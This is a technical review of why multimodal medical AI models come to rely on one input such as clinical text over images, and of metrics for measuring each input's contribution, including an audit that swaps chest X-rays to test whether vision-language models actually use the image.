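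For new cases, the network's error is close to p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that each modality wins, and μ₁ and μ₂ are the shares of patients for whom each modality's data is insufficient. Suppose the text is insufficient for 2% of patients and the image for 6%, and text wins for three-quarters of the diagnoses. The joint network would be wrong for about 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 6% = 3% of patients, while a network trained on text alone would be wrong for 2%. If the weak cases in the two inputs were independent, only 0.12% of patients would have insufficient data in both, so a network that used both inputs well could make far fewer errors than either of these networks.

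One part of the theorem is weaker than the paper's description of it. The theorem guarantees that the losing encoder, tested alone, has an error rate of at least 1/K, which the paper calls almost random guessing. With 100 classes, that minimum is only 1%, while random guessing would be wrong 99% of the time. One would expect an error rate of 1/K if the encoder had missed the pattern for a single class.

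The result also does not apply to many medical models. It holds when the number of classes is sufficiently large, but a model that predicts death in hospital has only two. It does not cover deep encoders or fusion by attention, and Huang, Lin and colleagues explicitly exclude pretrained encoders. Shahid and Iqbal's chest X-ray classifier kept its pretrained encoders fixed, so joint training could not have damaged them. Joint training could still have given the image too little weight in the final classifier, as in the first example above.

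### Representation collapse

Differences in learning speed are one possible cause. *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (Chaudhuri, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) gives another explanation, attributing the problem to noise and to neurons that respond to more than one input.

A neuron in the layer that combines the notes and the X-ray may respond both to the word "effusion", which is useful, and to random grain in the image, which isn't. Training can't remove the grain by weakening the neuron without also losing the word, so the grain stays in the combined signal and interferes with useful features of the X-ray. According to one of the paper's theorems, as the share of such mixed neurons approaches 100%, learning the features that suffer from this interference stops reducing the loss. The model then ends up relying on the notes, even though the image also contains evidence.

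The paper also gives a lower bound on the share of mixed neurons. With M modalities, it is

M(M − 1) · (size of the smallest encoder output)² / (total size of all encoder outputs)²

Chaudhuri and colleagues describe this as quadratic growth in the number of modalities. But if all the encoder outputs are the same size, the formula simplifies to 1 − 1/M. The bound rises from 50% with two modalities to 75% with four and then levels off. The risk still increases with each added input, but less steeply than it would with quadratic growth.

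In this account, networks end up with mixed neurons because gradient descent tends to change the weights along only a few independent directions, too few to store every feature separately. The supporting theorems assume that all features carry the same amount of unique information about the label, and the researchers say the unequal case is still open. Medical features are rarely equal in this way. In Liang and colleagues' estimates for MIMIC, for example, only one of the two inputs carried any unique information.

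This study used hospital data, unlike most work on the causes of dominance. The researchers trained fusion models on MIMIC-IV to predict death and readmission, identified the input that the model ignored, and compared two versions of that input's encoder. The first was trained only through the fusion model, while the second was also trained to make the prediction by itself. The first encoder's output was less predictive of the outcome, and the gap widened as the researchers added modalities. The greedy learner hypothesis predicts the same pattern, because each added modality is another input that could reduce the error before the ignored input's encoder can learn from it.

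In a second test, more specific to their theory, they multiplied the strength of the ignored input to force the model to use it. At around four times the normal strength, the combined representation suddenly had fewer independent dimensions than the ignored input's encoder produced when trained alone. This suggests that the model was drawing information about the input from a cramped set of shared features. The result is good evidence that limited room plays a part in this model, but it doesn't show how often this happens in other models.

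These explanations may all be partly right. Noise makes an input slower to learn from, so the text branch could reduce the remaining error before the image branch learns much from a noisy scan. The noisy scan could also share neurons with a useful phrase in the notes. Which explanation applies matters when a developer chooses a remedy, because slowing down the text branch would not by itself remove the noise from the image.

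### A head start in language

*Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) describes a typical training sequence for vision-language models. Its language models first trained on text from 16 sources, including medicine, with at least 50 billion tokens available from each. The next stage trained only the projector, the small network that links the image encoder to the language model. The last stage used about 2 million examples that paired images with instructions and 1.5 million that contained only text.

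Such a model already has a language prior before it receives its first image. This prior is a set of expectations about which answer is likely to follow a given question. For example, the model may have learned from medical text that an elderly smoker with weight loss and a persistent cough could well have lung cancer. That expectation is useful if the model revises it based on the X-ray. But on training questions where the expectation is usually right, the model has little error from which to learn to revise it.

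The wording of a question can also give away part of the answer. For example, "How large is the pleural effusion?" implies that there is fluid around the lungs. If a model already assigns 95% probability to the right answer from the question alone, the image pathway receives a tenth of the error it would receive with an even guess, because the probability on the wrong answer is 5% instead of 50%.

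Most words in a correct written answer can be predicted without the image. In the sentence "There is a small left pleural effusion", the words "small" and "left" depend on what the X-ray shows, but "effusion" is very likely to follow "pleural" in ordinary medical English. A model trained to predict every word can lower its loss a good deal by getting better at the predictable ones.

*Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) supports this account. It used a measure called visual information gain to concentrate training on material for which the image matters. The resulting models gave a larger share of their attention to image tokens, and their scores on text-only tests stayed about the same. Attention is an imperfect guide to what determines an answer, but the result suggests that reliance on text comes partly from the choice of training examples and isn't fixed by the model's design.

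Question wording also affects accuracy. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) tested 11 models on 540 images, with four versions of the question for each image. All of the models did worse on the version whose text was written to reveal as little as possible, and models with downloadable weights declined the most. Without the images, the accuracy of those downloadable models fell to between 1% and 9%. The benchmark's questions are therefore hard to answer by guessing, so a model that scores well on them must be getting some information from the image. The same models may not use the image when a question is easier to answer without it.

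It is less certain where the prior operates inside a model. Language models alternate between attention layers and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. *FADE* (2026) finds that visual evidence comes through attention, while the language prior comes from certain feed-forward layers, which can override that evidence. Weakening those layers' output reduced the prior's dominance without retraining. So in some cases the model takes in the relevant part of the image but loses the information at a later step.

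Learning from text first may also do lasting damage, though this claim is more speculative. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) found that early training has a lasting effect on whether a network combines its inputs, even when the inputs are as similar as the two views from a stereo camera. Its analysis suggests that a network trained first on text and then on images will fail to capture the synergy between the two, and it recommends training on all modalities from the start. The controlled experiments used pairs of images, so extending the finding to language models is conjecture. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* provides some evidence against the strongest version of the claim, because later training did shift models toward the image.

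In Lotfinia and colleagues' audit, LLaVA-Med-7B answered Yes to every question, which is consistent with a model that has a strong prior and makes little use of the image. The constant answer alone does not identify the cause, because a model could also learn to say Yes from an unbalanced set of training questions, or interpret X-rays too poorly for them to change its output.

### Small cohorts, unequal inputs and labels taken from text

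Medical datasets have several features that probably make these problems worse, one of which is their small size. Suppose a hospital has 200 patients with both scans and notes, and an encoder turns each scan into 1,024 numbers. With so many numbers per patient, a linear classifier can almost always fit the 200 training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. A low training loss is then very weak evidence that the scans contain signs of disease.

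This kind of memorization can make a model rely on either input. If it memorizes the scans first, it may neglect informative notes and do badly on new patients. If it fits every label from the notes first, no training error remains from which it can learn to use the scans. The linear theory predicts a permanent bias in this second case. A larger cohort is harder to memorize, which leaves more unexplained cases where the second input can help.

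Developers often try to prevent memorization with regularization, a penalty that discourages a model from using many or large weights. The penalty can also push a model to rely on a single input, because using one input is often the easiest way to keep the penalty low. When Wu and colleagues trained networks on front and rear views of objects, stronger penalties led to greater reliance on one view. It would be worth checking whether the same happens in small medical cohorts, where developers have the most reason to regularize.

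Inputs also differ greatly in how many numbers they contain. A fusion model might join an image vector of 1,024 numbers to 16 laboratory values. If all the numbers have a similar scale and the classifier's weights start at zero, a training step on one patient raises the margin for that patient, and each input contributes to the increase in proportion to the squared length of its vector. The image then accounts for 1,024 / 1,040, or 98%, of the increase, even if only a few of its numbers are related to the disease.

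For a single patient, much of that change is memorization. Across many patients, the irrelevant image features tend to cancel out while a consistently informative laboratory value keeps gaining weight, so the model does not always come to rely on the larger input. A small cohort has fewer patients over whom the irrelevant features can cancel. Chaudhuri and colleagues' bound is weak in this case. If the encoder outputs had 768 and 16 numbers, it would guarantee only that at least 0.08% of neurons are mixed.

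Even in a large dataset, labels can favour text if software extracts them from radiology reports, because a text branch can quickly learn to recognize the words that determined them. The image branch has to learn what the disease looks like and also predict what the radiologist chose to write down. This difference helps to explain why Shahid and Iqbal's classifier did so much better with the report alone than with X-rays and the clinical indication.

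Training on labels that software extracts from radiology reports can even penalize a model for reading the image correctly. Suppose radiologists failed to mention a finding in 5% of the patients who had it, and the software labeled those patients as not having it. An image branch that correctly detected the finding in those patients would be marked wrong, and training would push it to agree with the reports. A text branch that repeated the omissions would have no error on those patients.

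Billing codes create a similar bias toward notes, because coders assign them largely from the written record. When clinicians document heart failure, both the code and the discharge summary will usually reflect it. An electrocardiogram or X-ray is less directly connected to the code, and a disease that nobody documented may have no code. By contrast, Yin and colleagues identified deaths from discharge status, which does not depend on how a coder interprets the notes. The same model can therefore benefit more from relying on text when it predicts a diagnosis code than when it predicts death.

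## Measuring how much each input contributes

To find out which inputs a model used, researchers remove, replace or shuffle an input and record what changes. Some measures based on this method estimate how useful an input could be to a well-trained model, while others estimate how much a particular model depends on it. If a model ignores an informative scan, the scan would score high on the first kind of measure and near zero on the second.

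In the formulas below, V is a performance score such as accuracy or AUROC, and the brackets list the available inputs. For example, V(lab, scan) is the score with both a laboratory test and a scan.

### Comparison with single-modality models

The most common check is to train one model on both inputs and another on the laboratory test alone, then subtract:

gain from the scan = V(lab, scan) − V(lab)

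Raju and colleagues made this comparison for X-rays and their reports, and found no significant gain over the report alone.

Because each score comes from a different model, the result is weak evidence of how the combined model works. A gain near zero could mean that the combined model ignores the scan, or that it uses the scan but has learned less from the laboratory test. A positive gain is also ambiguous. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, point out that small differences between models often come from random starting weights or from how thoroughly researchers tuned each model.

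### Removing an input at test time

Ablation keeps one trained model and takes an input away:

drop for the scan = V(lab, scan) − V(lab, blank scan)

An auditor who hides part of an input has to choose what to replace it with. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) used two kinds of replacement for hidden parts of medical images. One method used random values with the same mean and spread as the rest of that modality, and another used zeros.

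Redundant inputs can make ablation misleading. If a model averages two repeats of the same laboratory test, removing either one barely changes performance, but removing both reduces it to chance. An auditor who removed one input at a time would conclude that neither mattered. The choice of metric also affects the result. In the earlier example with a laboratory test and an independent scan, removing the scan lowers AUROC but not accuracy.

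### Shuffling an input across patients

An auditor can avoid blank inputs by using real ones from other patients. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, keep a test case's other inputs, replace one modality with that of a randomly chosen case, and check whether the answer is still right. They repeat this with several random replacements per case and average the results:

perceptual score = [accuracy with correct inputs − accuracy with one modality shuffled] / Z

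Z makes scores comparable. It is either the model's own accuracy or 100% minus the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. The score can be negative if the modality was making the model less accurate.

Outside medicine, the method showed that a leading model called CSS hardly needed the right images to answer yes-or-no questions about everyday photographs. It answered 83.1% correctly with the right images and 82.5% with shuffled ones.

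A low score is harder to interpret when one diagnosis is much more common than the others. For example, suppose a model repeats the result of a scan that is right 80% of the time, both for patients with the disease and for those without it. If half the patients have the disease, shuffling the scans cuts accuracy from 80% to 50%. If only 10% have it, most patients receive a scan from someone with the same diagnosis, and accuracy falls only to 69%. The drop shrinks from 30 points to 11, although the model depends entirely on the scan in both cases. Dividing the drop by the model's original accuracy still gives different scores, 37.5% and 13.5%.

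*SHAPE* (Hu, Li and Zhou, 2022) argues that replacements from the same class and from a different class push the score in opposite directions, and recommends reporting the two separately. For the model that repeats the scan, the drop would be 0 points with same-diagnosis replacements and 60 points with different-diagnosis ones, however common the disease was.

### Projection onto an additive model

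A model can use two inputs by adding a contribution from each, so that a fever never changes how much a hazy patch counts. Hessel and Lee's method, empirical multimodally-additive function projection (EMAP), tests whether a model's accuracy depends on anything beyond this addition.

The auditor runs the model on every pairing of N patients' notes with N patients' scans, which takes N² runs and includes many mismatched pairs. The additive score for a patient is then

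(average score for this patient's notes with every scan) + (average score for this patient's scan with every set of notes) − (average score over all pairs)

These additive scores approximate the original scores as closely, in squared error, as any purely additive model could over those pairs. If they are as accurate as the original scores, interactions between the inputs did not improve accuracy on that dataset.

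If two markers indicate disease only when they differ, a model might give +1 when they differ and −1 when they match. All three averages are then zero, so every patient gets the same additive score. In a similar artificial test by Hessel and Lee, the projection reduced a neural network's accuracy from 99.0% to 53.8%. But it barely reduced performance on six of seven tasks built from social media posts. On one of those six, classifying the sentiment of tweets, a model capable of interactions scored 80.9% and a linear model scored 76.1%. The better model's additive version still scored 80.7%, so little of the difference came from interactions between text and images, which comparing the two models alone would not have shown.

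EMAP does not show which input a model uses. A model that ignores the scan loses nothing under the projection. Neither does an ideal model that combines the independent laboratory test and scan, because it simply adds their log-odds, about ±2.2 for the laboratory test and ±1.4 for the scan. Some of the mismatched pairs may also be medically impossible, such as a pregnancy note with a prostate scan. The number of runs is the square of the number of patients, so 10,000 patients would need 100 million runs. For large datasets, Hessel and Lee suggest repeated samples of about 500 cases, each needing 250,000 runs.

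### Conditional utilization rate

The greedy-learning experiments on hand gestures used a measure that works inside the network. For a model with a colour branch and a depth branch,

utilization(depth | colour) = [A(colour branch) − A(colour branch without depth)] / A(colour branch)

where A is the accuracy of that branch's own prediction. To remove the depth information, Wu and colleagues replaced the depth signal entering each fusion layer with its average over the training set. The colour branch still received a signal, but it was the same for every video.

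The calculation requires a network with separate branches and access to its internal layers, so a hospital couldn't apply it to a model available only through a vendor's website. The largest possible rate depends on the task. With 25 gestures, a branch that fell from 80% accuracy to chance would lose 95% of its accuracy. On a yes-or-no diagnosis with equally common answers, chance is 50%, so the loss would be only 37.5%. A modest rate on a diagnostic task can therefore mean that a branch learned nothing from its own input.

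### Shapley values

Ablating one input at a time misses redundancy, and the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, addresses this by testing every combination of inputs. It averages the improvement an input brings over all the orders in which the inputs could arrive. For modality i out of n,

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [V(S and i) − V(S)]

The sum covers every group S of modalities that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of modalities in the group. With two inputs, this reduces to

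φ(scan) = ½ [V(scan) − V(none)] + ½ [V(lab, scan) − V(lab)]

The four AUROC values come from the earlier example with the laboratory test and scan. A model with no input can't rank patients, so V(none) is 0.5. The last column uses the alternative scan that only copied the laboratory result with some random errors.

| | Independent scan | Copied scan |
|---|---|---|
| No input | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Laboratory test only | 0.900 | 0.900 |
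| Scan only | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Both | 0.954 | 0.900 |
| **Credit to the laboratory test** | **0.277** | **0.250** |
| **Credit to the scan** | **0.177** | **0.150** |

The independent scan's credit is ½ (0.800 − 0.500) + ½ (0.954 − 0.900) = 0.177. In each column, the two credits add up to the total improvement over chance, which is one of the properties that define the Shapley value. Another is that inputs with identical effects get identical credit. If a designer entered the laboratory result twice, as separate modalities, each copy would get 0.20.

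Redundant inputs therefore share the credit for the information they have in common. The copied scan gets 37.5% of the total and the independent scan gets 39%, although only the independent scan adds anything to the laboratory test. A developer who used Shapley shares to decide which scans to keep would treat the two almost alike.

Hu and colleagues add a cooperation score that can help to identify overlap:

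cooperation = V(lab, scan) − V(lab) − V(scan) + V(none)

The value is −0.30 for the copied scan, −0.246 for the independent one, and +0.5 for the two markers that indicate disease only when they differ. Because AUROC can't exceed 1, two strong inputs will always look partly redundant on that scale, so the second input can still be useful when the value is negative.

The four values in the table come from the best possible model for each set of inputs, so the credits describe the data. An auditor could instead take all four from a single trained model by blanking its inputs, and the credits would then describe that model. If the model ignored the scan, V(scan) would be 0.5, V(lab, scan) would equal V(lab), and the scan's credit would be zero.

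The number of combinations doubles with each added input, from 16 for four inputs to 2,048 for eleven. *MultiModN* (2023) accordingly describes Shapley calculations as computationally demanding and difficult or impossible to run while a model is in use.

### Shapley values across 14,324 hospital models

Soenksen, Ma and colleagues (2022) carried out a very large study of this kind with a system called Holistic AI in Medicine (HAIM), described in *Integrated multimodal artificial intelligence framework for healthcare applications*. They linked MIMIC-IV records to MIMIC-CXR images, giving 34,537 samples from 6,485 patients. The data fell into four modalities (tables, time series, text and images) and 11 narrower sources, such as laboratory results or electrocardiogram notes. Fixed encoders turned each source into numbers, and a method based on decision trees made predictions from these.

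They trained 14,324 models, one for every possible combination of sources on each of 12 tasks: ten chest findings, discharge within 48 hours and death within 48 hours. To calculate Shapley values, they set the AUROC with no data to 0.5 and took each modality's AUROC as the average over all models that used only sources from that modality.

Images contributed most to the predictions of chest findings. Time series, which included vital signs and laboratory results, contributed most to the predictions of length of stay and death. Every modality contributed positively to every task, but each added modality helped less than the one before, probably because the modalities overlapped.

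The study design gave images an advantage on the chest findings. Soenksen and colleagues excluded radiology notes from those tasks because the labels came from the notes. This was the right way to prevent leakage, but it removed the strongest text. Their image encoder had already been trained on CheXpert to recognize chest findings, and its outputs included 18 diagnosis probabilities. So the ranking depends partly on which inputs and encoders the researchers chose.

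The combined models' reported AUROC improvements of 6% to 33% are relative to the average single-source model, so the gain over the best single source could be much smaller. Because each combination of sources had its own model, the Shapley values measure how much each source in the hospital's data can contribute, but not whether a particular four-modality model ignored its images.

### Measuring how far the output moves

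Most of the measures above need correct labels and count an input only when it changes performance. *What are you looking at?* (Gapp, Tappeiner and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how much hiding parts of an input changes a trained model's output, whether toward the right answer or away from it.

They divide each modality into parts, such as patches of an image, words of a report or entries in a table. They hide one part, run the model again, and record the absolute change in each output. For an image, the hidden patch takes the mean pixel value of that image. A number in a table takes its average across the dataset, and a yes-or-no entry takes a neutral code that means neither. Adding the changes over all the parts and outputs, then averaging over patients, gives a total dᵢ for modality i. Its contribution is

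mᵢ = dᵢ / (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

The contributions add up to 1.

They tested the metric on three medical datasets. The first paired chest X-rays with reports for 3,677 patients, with the label words removed from the text. The second paired 16,266 retinal photographs with a table of details such as age and diabetes history. The third paired tumour outlines from head and neck CT scans with clinical data for 444 patients, to predict relapse. Each model used one of two image encoders, a convolutional network called ResNet or an attention-based vision transformer (ViT). It combined this encoder with either the language model Llama 2 or a small ordinary network.

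The table gives the percentage contribution of images in each model, followed by that of text or tabular data. The test score is in brackets. It is AUROC for the first two datasets and the c-index, a similar ranking measure for survival data, for relapse.

| Model | X-ray : report | Retinal photo : table | Tumour outline : table |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet + Llama 2 | 18 : 82 (0.927) | not tested | not tested |
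| ViT + Llama 2 | 13 : 87 (0.966) | not tested | not tested |
| ResNet + small network | 59 : 41 (0.892) | 92 : 8 (0.907) | 65 : 35 (0.705) |
| ViT + small network | 2 : 98 (0.904) | 67 : 33 (0.798) | 0 : 100 (0.605) |

The ViT with a small network relied almost entirely on the report in one dataset and on the clinical table in another. This clearly hurt performance in the second dataset, where the combined model ignored the tumour outlines and did worse than a ViT given only those outlines, which scored 0.678.

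A more balanced ratio did not guarantee a better model. The most balanced X-ray model had the lowest score of the four, below the 0.921 that a small network reached from the reports alone. The image accounted for only 13% of the output change in the best X-ray model, yet that model beat the best report-only model, which scored 0.941. The 92:8 retinal model's heavy reliance on the photographs seems reasonable, because the photographs alone gave 0.899 and the table alone 0.669, though Gapp and colleagues describe the model as tending toward collapse.

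They acknowledge that the size of the hidden parts affects the result. If the patches are too small, hiding one barely changes the output, and the metric underestimates the image's contribution. For the tumour outlines, they had to hide an eighth of the volume at a time to cover enough of the tumour. With the X-ray and the report each divided into 16 parts, instead of 196 patches and single words, the ratio for the most balanced X-ray model changed from 59 : 41 to 24 : 76, so an auditor would have reached the opposite conclusion about the same model's dominant modality.

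The metric also does not model interactions between modalities. If a fluid collection is visible on the X-ray and also mentioned in the report, hiding either the image or the report may change the model's output little, because the other still supports the same answer.

An input can strongly affect a model's output without being useful for prediction. In *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2025) trained networks on artificial data that contained no information about the labels. Their Shapley-based measure, InterSHAP, attributed 58% of the networks' behaviour to interactions between the inputs. The networks had learned to combine the inputs in ways that were useless for predicting the labels.

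### Blank inputs and the choice of baseline

Replacing a scan with a black rectangle removes its evidence, but it also gives the model an image unlike any in its training data. Accuracy may drop because the image is unfamiliar, so a drop does not prove that the model was using signs of disease. Hu and colleagues noticed that when every input is blank, the model gives one fixed answer that can depend on accidents of training, such as the random starting weights. They therefore replace the model's score on blank inputs with the score from always predicting the most common class. An auditor can avoid the blank-image problem by using real images from other patients, either shuffling them across a whole test set or swapping one at a time while keeping the question fixed.

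The choice of baseline can determine the result. In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, Kamalov (2026) studied models that predict whether people with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's disease within three years. He hid up to four modalities (brain MRI, amyloid PET scans, spinal fluid tests and genotype) from the records of 307 ADNI participants and compared five ways of handling the missing data. He calculated how much Shapley credit went to modalities the model had never received.

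The missing modalities received 12% to 23% of the total credit on average, and 28% to 45% when all four were missing. This can happen because the value substituted for a missing modality still moves the prediction away from the baseline that defines zero credit. A clinician who read that a PET scan contributed to a prediction would reasonably assume that the patient had been scanned.

When Kamalov filled each gap with the training average and used the same averages as the baseline, absent modalities got exactly zero credit. This was guaranteed because the filled-in values were identical to the baseline. With a baseline drawn from real training participants, absent modalities got 18% of the credit.

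### Attention maps

According to the systematic review *Challenges and proposed solutions in modeling multimodal medical data* (2025), attention weights and heatmaps such as Grad-CAM are among the most common ways to explain multimodal medical models. *Multi-Modal Multi-Instance Learning for Retinal Disease Recognition* (2021) adds up the attention weights for each type of eye scan and treats the totals as showing which modality the model "truly counts on".

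Attention weights do not show how much each input contributes to a model's prediction. An attention layer multiplies each weight by a vector of values and adds the results. If image tokens receive 70% of the weight but carry nearly the same values for every patient, they shift every patient's score by about the same amount. The text tokens, with 30% of the weight, then determine which patients rank highest. Later layers can also discard information that an earlier layer attended to.

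Heatmaps also don't measure how much an image contributes to a model's answer. *Quasi-multimodal-based pathophysiological feature learning for retinal disease diagnosis* (2026) reports that its model's Grad-CAM maps focused more precisely on lesions when it received several types of image. This is useful evidence about location, but software usually rescales each map so that its strongest region looks bright. A model that takes 2% of its answer from an image could therefore still produce a convincing map. The study separately calculated Shapley-based values to estimate each modality's contribution.

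### Averages and individual patients

A small average effect can come from different patterns. If shuffling the scans of 1,000 patients lowers accuracy by 3 percentage points, the scan may have mattered for only 30 people. Or the model may have lost 130 correct answers and gained 100, which would mean the scans were influencing many more decisions, often for the worse.

Several of the measures can give a result for each patient. Gat and colleagues calculate their score case by case before averaging, and *Feature Importance to Explain Multimodal Prediction Models* uses Shapley values to estimate how much each modality contributes to individual predictions of death after hip fracture surgery. In Gapp and colleagues' data, the X-ray model with an average ratio of 13 : 87 had a ratio of 24 : 76 for one patient with a medical device in the chest.

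Scores for individual patients are noisier than scores for a whole dataset because errors from the stand-in values no longer average out. On artificial data with a known rule that used only one input, Wenderoth and colleagues' measure correctly showed no interaction across the dataset, but its interaction scores for single examples averaged 1.8%. Single-example scores also varied widely for a trained network whose two inputs carried the same information. Interactions accounted for 37% of that network's behaviour on average, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points.

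## Testing whether an answer depends on the image

When an auditor removes the images from a test, the fall in a model's accuracy depends partly on how it answers without them. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced every chest X-ray in their audit with random noise, and then with a photograph of a cat. Three of the vision-language models they tested either declined to answer questions about findings or answered No. One of the three, Google's Gemma-4-26B, refused most of the questions paired with the cat photograph, usually because the image contained no chest.

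If a model answers No whenever the X-ray is removed, the resulting change in accuracy depends on the mix of patients and is a poor measure of how the model reads a real X-ray. A model's answers can also depend on what, if anything, replaces the X-ray. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B never answered Yes when it received noise, but it answered Yes to 30.5% of the questions when it received no image.

A more direct test keeps the question the same and replaces the X-ray with a real one from another patient. If the correct answer for the new X-ray is the opposite, a model that relies on the image should change its answer, while one that relies on the question will not.

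### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

Lotfinia and colleagues audited eight systems with downloadable weights. Five are vision-language models, two of them built for medicine. Two are text-only controls, which received the question without an image. The last is a vision-only reference that combines a fixed image encoder, RAD-DINO, with a simple classifier for each finding.

The 2,548 yes-or-no questions use X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. Of these, 1,400 ask about findings that are present about half the time. Another 452 ask about findings that are always present and that a radiologist has marked with a box. The remaining 696 ask whether a sentence from a report describes the X-ray correctly.

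For each of the 1,852 questions about findings, the researchers drew two replacement X-rays from other patients, one with the same label for that finding and one with the opposite label. They then took the questions that a system had originally answered correctly and calculated two percentages, the unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) and the opposite-label flip rate (OFR):

UAR = share of correct answers that stay the same after the same-label swap

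OFR = share of correct answers that change after the opposite-label swap

A high OFR alone is not enough, because a model that answered at random would change half its answers. The researchers therefore combine the two rates into what they call the swap specificity premium:

premium = OFR + UAR − 100

For Qwen3-VL-32B, this score is 48.4 + 74.3 − 100 = 22.7. A model that always says Yes keeps every answer under both swaps, so it scores 0 + 100 − 100 = 0. Random answers also score 50 + 50 − 100 = 0, and a perfect reader would score 100.

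| System | UAR | OFR | Premium | Accuracy, all questions (%) | Balanced accuracy where the image is needed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Uses the image** | | | | | |
| Vision-only reference | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 | 72.2 (findings only) | 66.0 (findings only) |
| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 | 68.8 | 63.4 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 | 58.2 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 | 65.0 | 61.0 |
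| **Unstable** | | | | | |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 | 46.6 | 48.9 |
| **Ignores the image** | | | | | |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100 | 0 | 0 | 47.9 | 50.0 |
| MedGemma-27B, text only | 100 | 0 | 0 | 55.3 | 53.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, text only | 100 | 0 | 0 | 40.7 | 43.3 |

Gemma's premium is slightly lower than its two rates imply because it includes only cases that the model answered under both swaps.

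The researchers set the rule for the three categories before they ran the opposite-label swap. A system uses the image if the 95% confidence interval for its premium lies above zero, and ignores it if no correct answer changes under either swap. Any other system counts as unstable. LLaVA-Med-7B received every X-ray but behaved exactly like the text-only controls. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the new image had the opposite label and 13.6% when it had the same label, so its answers depended on the image but apparently not on the diagnosis.

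The four systems that use the image kept between 40% and 52% of their correct answers after the opposite-label swap. Those answers did not necessarily come from the question, because the vision-only reference, which receives no text, kept 40.5%. Gemma kept only about six points more than this reference. On a yes-or-no question, a changed answer after this swap is also the correct one for the new X-ray, so OFR partly measures diagnostic skill. A model that examines the new X-ray but misreads it will have a low OFR.

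A positive premium doesn't prove that a model recognized the disease. The replacement X-rays match the original only on the label for one finding, so they may differ in medical devices, other diseases or the direction of the X-ray beam. Radiographers often take front-to-back X-rays with portable machines because the patient is too ill to stand, so the view can be a clue to disease. On the 680 questions for which the original and both replacements had the same view, the premiums of the systems that use the image ranged from 16.1 to 33.5, compared with 22.7 to 41.8 on all questions. Some of their apparent skill may therefore have come from such cues, although every system stayed in the same category.

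The categories also held on 1,380 questions from CheXpert, which comes from a different hospital. The systems that use the image had premiums of 26.3 to 51.5, and Mistral's was 0.8. This makes it less likely that the result depends on one hospital's images, but it can't rule out errors common to both sets of report-derived labels.

### How much of the score needs the image

The text-only version of MedGemma-27B answered 55.3% of all questions correctly, a higher score than two of the models that received the X-rays. It answered Yes to 92.6% of the questions about findings. This helped on the 452 questions for which the finding was always present, where it scored 91.8% and beat Gemma by 4.5 points. On the 1,400 questions more evenly divided between Yes and No answers, it scored 46.4%, less than the 53.6% it would have got by always answering No. Its overall score therefore depended on how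 many questions of each kind the test contained.

It also declined to answer 251 of the 696 questions about report sentences and asked for the image, which was reasonable. Counting every missing answer as wrong lowers its overall score to 49.8%.

Lotfinia and colleagues then compared the systems on the 1,976 questions that require an X-ray. These questions exclude findings that were always present and report sentences whose only error was in spelling or word choice. On questions that both the model and the text-only control answered, the model's balanced accuracy was higher by 10.4 points for Gemma, 7.7 for Qwen and 4.6 for MedGemma-1.5-4B.

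These models get some of the useful information in the image, but not all of it. The vision-only reference, which is far smaller than these models, beat the control by 16.5 points on the questions about findings. Its classifiers had trained on some of the same X-rays, but it did slightly worse on those than on the rest, so that overlap probably doesn't explain its lead.

Gemma and Qwen's advantage over the control came from the questions about findings. When they judged whether a sentence from a report was correct, their balanced accuracy did not differ significantly from the control's. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use such models to check draft reports.

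### Covering the marked region

A swap can show that an answer depends on the image but not on which part. For the 452 findings with a box, the researchers covered the marked region with a black rectangle and counted how many correct answers changed. They also covered a region of the same size elsewhere, either in a far corner or at a comparable position, usually the mirror image on the other side of the chest. Subtracting one percentage from the other gives the effect of hiding the marked region in particular:

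net effect = answers changed by covering the marked region − answers changed by covering an equal region elsewhere

With the comparable position as the control, Qwen's net effect was 4.0 points (17.5 − 13.5), so most of its changes could have been caused simply by a black rectangle on the chest. The net effect was 19.8 points for Gemma and 18.2 for MedGemma-1.5-4B.

The results varied greatly between findings. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that changed when the rectangle covered the marked region.

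| Finding | Gemma-4-26B | MedGemma-1.5-4B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid in the lung tissue (edema) | 50.0 | 69.7 | 29.6 |
| Pneumonia | 46.2 | 53.1 | 34.5 |
| Enlarged heart | 48.0 | 35.1 | 3.0 |
| Lung tissue filled with fluid or other material (consolidation) | 9.2 | 37.7 | 32.7 |
| Partly collapsed lung (atelectasis) | 27.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Lung opacity | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |

The swaps showed similar differences between conditions. After the opposite-label swap, the four systems that use the image changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation. For partly collapsed lungs, three of the four changed only 2% to 6%. A hospital that wants a model to detect a particular disease would need to run the test for that disease.

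A model may still use the image even if covering the marked region changes few of its answers. The vision-only reference had no evidence except the image, yet covering the region changed only 6.3% of its correct answers. A rectangle can leave plenty of evidence visible. Pneumonia may affect both lungs, for example, and in 176 of the 452 cases the radiologist had drawn other boxes for the same finding, which stayed uncovered.

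The boxes are also imprecise. Two radiologists reviewed 120 of them, and one judged that only 58 covered the main location of the finding, while the other accepted only 47. Each accepted at most one of the 15 boxes for edema, so the edema figure, the highest in the table, is also among the least reliable.

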